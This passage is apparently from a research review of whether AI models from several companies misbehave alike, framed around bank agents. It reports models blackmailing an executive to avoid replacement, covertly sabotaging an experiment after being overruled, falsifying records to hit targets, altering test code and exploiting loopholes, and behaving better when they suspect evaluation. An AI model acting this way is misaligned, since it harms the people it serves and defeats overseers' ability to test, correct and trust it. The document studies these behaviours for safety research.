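When the model believed that the grader rewarded completing the task, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high for the early version and about 68 times as high for the late version. The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it learned anything from the documents, so believing that the grader rewarded completing the task did not make an honest model dishonest. The larger change came when the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

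These results matter for the bank because the same late version kept or broke its promise depending on its beliefs. Suppose two companies' models both learn to seek reward, but one company's graders reward saving the customer's money while the other's punish any breach of the limit. At the bank, the first model might make an unauthorized transfer and the second might refuse, even though they share a wrong goal. If neither model expects to be graded, their shared goal doesn't clearly favor either action, so they could act alike or differently.

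Evidence is mixed on whether models from several companies share this goal. Højmark and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic that early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check, and that a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Claude Fable 5 reasoned about graders more as training went on, and altering its internal representation of the grader changed its behavior. Models from both companies thus pay some attention to graders. But a model could be aware of a grader without siding with it against its developers, and the cited reports did not use the test that Højmark and colleagues applied to o3.

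*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tested directly for the effect in another developer's model. It compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the increase seen in o3. This suggests that reinforcement learning does not inevitably make a model side with its grader. But it was a course project on one model, and Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect. The invented documents may also have failed to influence the model during its tasks. Højmark and colleagues found that models often failed to recall such documents in some of their tests.

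Two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests also gave different results. For the one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the difference in coding style between the two beliefs was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The difference increased far less for the one based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's view that this model had learned to cheat less thoroughly. Training different models to cheat therefore does not necessarily give them an equally strong tendency to try to please graders.

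### The same step towards different goals

Models can also exploit a flaw in their training without thinking about a grader. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its designers did not intend, from reward-seeking, in which it reasons about what earns reward and acts accordingly. In one case of reward-hacking, an agent in a boat-racing game spun in circles to collect points, though it had no concept of a reward. A reward-seeking model might refuse to cheat because it expects graders to catch it.

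*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested language models in four flawed environments, including one that let them tamper with their reward and one that let them evaluate themselves. The models often learned to exploit the flaws. If several companies used environments with the same flaw, their models could learn the same forbidden action for different reasons, or merely as a habit.

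Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that some intermediate steps are useful for almost any final goal. An agent is usually more likely to achieve its goals if it keeps running, acquires resources and prevents others from changing those goals. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. On this view, companies' models could misbehave in similar ways even if underspecification gave each a different wrong goal.

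The next table shows how an agent with each of three goals might act when an unauthorized transfer could save a customer's money. In each case, the agent can make the transfer, and nothing but its goal affects its choice.

| Agent's goal | Believes the grader rewards saving the money | Believes the grader rewards respecting the limit | Expects no grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do what the customer intends | Asks permission | Asks permission | Asks permission |
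| Please the grader | Transfers the money | Asks permission | Unclear |
| Keep the balance high | Transfers the money | Transfers the money | Transfers the money |

In the first situation, the agents with wrong goals both make the transfer, so a bank could not tell those goals apart. The second situation separates them, but the agent that wants to please the grader then acts the same as the one with the intended goal. Researchers would have to compare two companies' models across several such situations to find out whether the models share a goal. The contrastive method could create these situations by changing the models' beliefs while leaving the banking task the same.

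A model can also learn to treat an intermediate step as a goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with what they consider a good way to get it. For example, customers want high balances mostly so that they can pay for other things. If several companies believe that high balances are a sign of good service and reward them, their models could all learn the same wrong goal of valuing the balance itself, even if the companies train on different data.

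Instrumental convergence is a weaker basis for predicting what agents working at a bank will do in a particular run. A step that helps with most goals may be a bad choice in a given case. For example, an agent that wants to keep running has a reason to avoid an unauthorized transfer if the bank would shut it down for making one. The argument assumes that agents plan ahead for their goals, but an agent that repeats a habit from training may not. It also predicts broad kinds of behavior rather than specific actions. Two agents that want more resources might empty the same account, or one might open a line of credit while the other looks for more computing power.

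## Tests that tempt many models to misbehave

Researchers can look for shared misbehavior without first working out what goals models have learned. They put models from several companies in the same situation, where breaking a rule is useful, and count how often each model breaks it.

### Blackmail in a simulated office

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 of its own and other companies' models this way. Each model handled a fictional company's email and had instructions to serve American interests. The emails revealed that the company was abandoning that aim, that an executive was about to replace the model, and that he was having an affair. Across 100 runs each, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. The 16 models averaged 62%, and only Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed him.

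In a control version with no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. The change in circumstances therefore made almost every model more likely to commit the same serious misdeed, which is the danger for the bank. If 10,000 agents had been split equally among these 16 models, about 6,200 would have attempted blackmail.

The models committed the same misdeed partly because the researchers left them few other options. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that nobody could overrule him in time. Anthropic designed the test this way so that misbehavior would take one form that was easy to count, which makes the test a funnel in the sense used earlier. An agent at a bank usually has more options, so two agents that are equally willing to break a rule might break different ones. Even in this test, some models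 did something else. In one run a Claude model revealed the affair to the executive's wife, and in another Gemini 2.5 Flash revealed it to all employees.

Other versions of the test removed either the conflict over goals or the threat of replacement. One of them gave the model a chance to leak military blueprints to a rival company instead of a chance to blackmail someone. The table gives the results for six of the 16 models.

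| Model | Blackmail: threat and goal conflict | Blackmail: threat only | Leak: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |

GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta blackmailed the executive equally often in the first version. When only the threat remained, GPT-4.1 never did so, while Grok 3 Beta still did half the time. Different causes seem to have led the two models to blackmail. A bank that removed one cause of misbehavior might therefore stop one company's agents but not another's.

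### The effect of searching for a scenario

The researchers revised the scenario's prompts until Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 misbehaved more often, so the rates for those two models are a poor guide to how they act in general.

When researchers choose scenarios because one model misbehaves in them, the other models' rates of misbehavior help show whether the models tend to misbehave together. Suppose that models A and B each misbehave in 5% of possible scenarios, and that their misbehavior is independent. If a researcher tries scenarios until A misbehaves, B still has only a 5% chance of misbehaving in the chosen scenario. If B misbehaves in most scenarios chosen this way, the two models' misbehavior must be correlated.

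Anthropic says its researchers would not necessarily have expected prompts tuned on Claude to work so well on other companies' models. The nine models from other companies blackmailed the executive in 58% of runs on average, the same average as the five Claude models that the researchers had not used to tune the prompts. So in this scenario, the temptation carried over to other companies' models about as well as it did to other Claude models, though the comparison is rough because the models also differed in ability and age.

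Estimating the size of the correlation would require the models' misbehavior rates in the scenarios that the researchers tried and discarded. It is also unclear whether the search found a weakness that the models share because of similar training or a situation that would tempt any agent with a goal to protect. Shared errors on a benchmark are ambiguous in the same way, because a question may be hard for every model.

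Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether its situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it said it was being evaluated. If models from several companies can recognize tests, they could all behave well during testing and misbehave together afterwards.

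### Open and hidden interference

The researchers' follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), tested newer models. In one scenario, a model works on a fictional AI company's research project. The model has objected to an experiment because of the experiment's effect on another model, but the team has decided to go ahead. Twelve models each faced this scenario 20 times. The table shows how often six of them interfered with the experiment without permission, either secretly or while telling the team.

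| Model | Covert sabotage | Disclosed interference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

All 12 models sometimes overrode the team openly, and they did so in more than a third of all runs. But one model accounted for almost all of the covert sabotage, and the ten models other than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 never sabotaged the experiment covertly in 200 runs. Whether these models misbehave alike therefore depends on which kind of misbehavior one counts. The distinction matters to the bank because it may be able to reverse an unauthorized transfer that an agent reports at once.

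The researchers again searched for a scenario that would elicit misbehavior, working mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet Claude Opus 4.5 never covertly sabotaged the experiment, and neither did Gemini 3.5 Flash, from the same developer as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unlike the blackmail, covert sabotage hardly carried over to other models.

Twenty runs are too few to rule out rare behavior. A model that sabotages covertly in 1% of runs has an 82% chance of showing no case in 20 runs (0.99²⁰), yet 10,000 agents using it would produce about 100 cases. Lynch and colleagues also warn against ranking the models, because a low rate may only mean that nobody found the version of the scenario that tempts that model most. Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected a test in 12 of its 20 runs, far more often than most other models. It sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight,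 so its suspicion doesn't clearly explain what it did.

In another scenario, GPT-5.5 misbehaved in opposite ways in different runs. It worked for the founder of a failing company who had paid himself some of the money due to investors. In one run it helped him hide the payment. In a second it refused to send investors a misleading figure, and in a third it warned them not to rely on the figure after the founder had told it to stop acting. Two agents in such a situation could both break their instructions, with one harming the people the other was trying to protect.

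### Forty scenarios and two framings

A single scenario can show how often each model misbehaves, but it takes many to show whether models misbehave in the same situations. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents ODCV-Bench, which has 40 scenarios, most of them set in workplaces such as hospitals, banks and warehouses. In each, an agent has a numerical target that it cannot reach honestly. For example, an agent that schedules vaccine deliveries must either let the drivers rest and miss its punctuality target, or falsify their rest records.

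Each scenario has a mandated framing, which orders the agent to reach the target, and an incentivized framing, which only makes clear that reaching it would be good. Four language models score the severity of each run from 0 to 5, and a median score of 3 or more counts as misbehavior. In the latest version, misbehavior rates for 12 models range from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, with GPT-5.5 at 21.2%.

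Similar rates do not show that two models misbehave together. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B each misbehaved in 35 of 80 runs, or 43.8%. These could have been the same 35 runs, for a φ of 1, or runs with no overlap, for a φ of −0.78. If their misbehavior were independent, they would have misbehaved together in about 15 runs.

A table with a row for each scenario and a column for each model would show whether models misbehave in the same scenarios. Comparing two columns gives φ for that pair of models. The rows show how many scenarios led nearly every model to misbehave, which can't be worked out from the pairwise figures. The ODCV-Bench website, *Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, has such a table for 12 earlier models. For the newer models, Li and colleagues have released the records of the runs, and the totals in their paper are enough to calculate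 the average correlation.

Different models misbehaved in the same scenarios about 1.6 times as often as they would have if each had misbehaved independently, at its own average rate in every scenario. This estimate uses the appendices, which list how many runs involved misbehavior in each scenario. A scenario with k such runs has k(k − 1)/2 pairs of them, which comes to 1,710 pairs over the 40 scenarios. In 109 of these pairs, both runs came from the same model, one with each framing. The other 1,601 pairs were of different models, compared with about 1,000 expected if the models were independent.

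The next table shows this as correlations. It also includes two pairs of related models whose joint results are in the appendices, and the average correlation between the same model's runs under the two framings.

| Two runs of the same scenario | φ |
|---|---|
| Different models (average over all pairs that can be calculated) | 0.33 |
| Same model, one run with each framing (average) | 0.57 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, same framing | 0.61 |
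| Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, same framing | 0.66 |

So different models' misbehavior is correlated, but less strongly than one model's misbehavior under two sets of instructions. The correlation within the two pairs of related models is about as strong as that within a single model given different instructions. Two pairs are too few to establish that developers matter in general, and the average for different models mixes runs with the same and different instructions. Li and colleagues also ran each combination only once, at the lowest possible randomness, so their results don't directly measure variation between runs.

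The scenarios probably account for much of the correlation. In each of two scenarios, models misbehaved in 20 of the 24 runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 produced two of the four honest runs. In four others, no model misbehaved. If the scenario made no difference, most scenarios would have had between 3 and 12 runs with misbehavior, but 21 of the 40 fell outside that range. If 10,000 agents ran on these 12 models in equal numbers, about 3,100 would misbehave in an average scenario, about 8,300 in each of the two worst, and close to zero in the four best.

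A small change in an agent's role can change how many models misbehave. In one scenario the agent checked experimental results for a journal submission, and in another it made nearly the same checks for a grant renewal. Agents misbehaved in 16 of 24 runs of the first scenario and 1 of 22 runs of the second. Since each model had two runs per scenario, at least seven models misbehaved in the first and had no recorded misbehavior in the second. Li and colleagues suggest that the models may perceive different risks or standards of accountability in the two settings. If so, agents from many companies could treat cheating as acceptable in the same settings, and a bank might not know in advance which settings those are.

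The correlation has two weaknesses as evidence. No person checked the scores, so if the judging models misread a scenario, they could misscore many runs at once, as faulty tests do on SWE-bench. The scores also measure only how serious an act was, so two agents with the same score may have done different things. One may have invented data and the other hidden it, much as two agents could fail the same software task with different mistakes.

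A model can know a rule and still break it. On ODCV-Bench, Li and colleagues had each model judge its own runs afterwards. In 247 of the 298 runs that involved misbehavior (83%), the model recognized that its actions had been unethical.

### Shortcuts in ordinary tasks

Unlike most tasks, these scenarios offered no honest way to succeed. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models data-processing and programming tasks that they could complete either honestly or by taking shortcuts, such as altering the code that measured their results. The models took a shortcut in anywhere from 0% of cases, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to 13.9%, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

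DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero, had a rate of only 0.6%. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. If models misbehaved alike simply because they had learned from the same text, these two should have had similar rates. Training after pretraining can evidently make closely related models behave differently.

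The kinds of shortcut the models took also suggest that similar later training could make different companies' models misbehave alike, whether or not they learn to seek reward as a goal. R1-Zero mostly skipped required steps or altered what was being measured, as did OpenAI's o1, o3 and o4-mini, which also learned to reason through extensive reinforcement learning. V3, which comes from the same company as R1-Zero, mostly used answers that it found in nearby files.

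This comparison covers only one pair of models, though, and Thaman notes that everything about their later training differed, not just the use of reinforcement learning. The samples were also small, with about 275 graded items per model. V3's rate corresponds to one or two cases and R1-Zero's to about 38. That difference is far too large to be chance, but finer breakdowns are less reliable. The seven models with rates above 3% all took shortcuts most often in one particular kind of task and least often in another, which would suggest that the same tasks tempt them. But V3's reported rate in each kind of task would amount to less than one case, so it is unclear how these breakdowns relate to the sample the paper describes.

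A clearer pattern appeared when Thaman made the honest solution harder and left the shortcuts unchanged. All 13 models took shortcuts more often, including the two Claude models that had never done so before. The average rate rose from 4.6% to 9.2%. In the earlier example of the false report, a similar rise in every agent's probability of misbehaving endangered the bank, even though most agents still behaved properly.

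Defenders can also fix the common cause. When Thaman restricted access to files and checked each step, the overall rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no significant drop in task success. A bank could likewise protect its transfer form against every company's agents without finding out why each might misuse it.

Different models use different loopholes. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in text-based games so that a program could detect every use of them. The table shows how often five of the 12 models they tested used each of three kinds of loophole.

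| Model | Reading a hidden solution | Exploiting a bug in the game | Reading the opponent's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% |

Grok 4.1 Fast and GLM-5.1 had similar average rates across these three loopholes and a fourth (28.5% and 25.9%), but Grok mostly read hidden solutions, while GLM mostly read its opponent's instructions. Across all 12 models, the correlation between the rates for hidden solutions and for bugs is 0.01. Roth and colleagues conclude that how a model behaves with one loophole does not predict how it behaves with another. A bank that tested agents with one kind of temptation would therefore learn little about how they respond to others.

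These are mild forms of misbehavior. The instructions required the models to follow the rules of the game but didn't specify which files they could open, so some models may have opened a file out of curiosity. The models also needed a chance to discover the loopholes. In a series of ten word games, only three models ever read the hidden solution. They often didn't do so until several games had passed, but after the first time they nearly always did it again. So chance may decide when an agent first misbehaves but have much less influence on what it does afterwards.

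### A general factor in alignment scores

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) seems to show a much stronger connection between models' misbehavior. Petrova and Burden tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, such as flattering users, deceiving them and resisting shutdown. Most scenarios are conversations in which the pressure on the model can increase from turn to turn, and some include simulated tools. Another language model scored each response from 1 to 5. Models that did well on one behavior tended to do well on the others, and a single factor explained 60.2% of the variation.

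This factor comes from principal component analysis, a method that looks for a weighted sum of the 37 scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between models. The researchers first standardized each score:

z = (model's score − average score of all models on that behavior) / standard deviation of those scores.

Each behavior then has a variance of 1, so the total is 37. The first component has a variance of 22.28, which is 60.2% of the total.

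Subtracting the average removes the information the bank needs. The z values for each behavior average zero whether most models scored well or badly on it, so the factor can't reveal a weakness that all the models share. Petrova and Burden also left out 27 scenarios on which all the models received identical scores. That was reasonable, because those scenarios can't show how models differ, but they are also the ones on which the models agreed perfectly, whether they all behaved well or all behaved badly.

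An example with three models shows that either quantity can be high without the other. Suppose that, for every behavior, model A fails 10% of the scenarios, B fails 30% and C fails 50%, and that each model's failures fall at random. One factor then explains nearly all the differences in the scores, because A is always best and C is always worst. Yet φ is zero for every pair, because knowing that A failed a scenario doesn't help predict whether B failed it. Now suppose that all three models fail the same 30% of scenarios. Their scores are identical, so there are no differences for a factor to explain, but φ is 1 for every pair.

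The unstandardized scores do hint at a shared weakness. Fourteen of the 24 models, including the top three, did worse at resisting manipulation than at any of the other five groups of behaviors. This suggests that some attacks might work on many companies' agents, but it doesn't show that the same attack would work on each of them. Petrova and Burden have published the scores for every scenario, so anyone could calculate the correlations directly.

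The factor may still help predict which agents are most likely to misbehave in an untested situation. It correlates with general ability (0.72 across 19 models), so part of it may reflect how well the models understood the scenarios. It also fits poorly with the results of Roth and colleagues, who found almost no relation between models' use of hidden solutions and their use of bugs. One possible reason for the mismatch is that a single judge scored all 37 behaviors and may have rewarded the same style of response in each. Another is that models that generally behave well in conversation may still take particular shortcuts in a game. With 24 models and 37 behaviors, the factor could also change if the researchers tested other models.

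### Similar errors and different conduct

If the argument from shared errors to shared misbehavior is right, models that make the same mistakes will also misbehave alike. The best test would compare both errors and misbehavior in the same set of models, but the existing evidence allows only a rough comparison. In Toloka's office tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's errors were more like those of GPT models than those of earlier Claude models. In ODCV-Bench, however, Claude Opus 4.7 misbehaved in 0% of its runs and GPT-5.5 in 21.2%.

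This is suggestive at most, because the two tests used different tasks and harnesses, and neither was designed to be compared with the other. One measures whether models make identical errors when they fail, while the other measures only the overall rate of misbehavior. Claude Opus 4.7 may also have recognized some of the scenarios as tests.

Still, chance is unlikely to explain the gap in ODCV-Bench, where GPT-5.5 misbehaved in 17 of 80 runs. In Lynch and colleagues' scenario, GPT-5.5 also interfered openly more often than Claude Opus 4.7 (seven runs to two), though that difference could be due to chance. One explanation is that companies train models separately for competence and for conduct. For example, two companies' models could misunderstand a refund policy in the same way, even if only one company trains its model to report a missed target honestly.

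A gap this large limits how closely the two models' misbehavior can be correlated. φ is undefined if either model never misbehaves. If Claude Opus 4.7's true rate were 3%, and it misbehaved only in situations where GPT-5.5 did too, φ would still be no higher than 0.34. Yet a customer who used GPT-5.5 to check Claude's work would get no protection when Claude misbehaved, because GPT-5.5 would misbehave in the same situations.

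A proper comparison would measure, for many pairs of models, how often both models leave the same wrong entry in routine tasks and how strongly their misbehavior correlates across tempting scenarios, with several runs of each. It would also account for the models' ability and how often each one misbehaves overall. If pairs with more similar errors still had more strongly correlated misbehavior, error benchmarks could help warn of shared misbehavior. If the two measures were unrelated, a bank would have to test for shared misbehavior directly.
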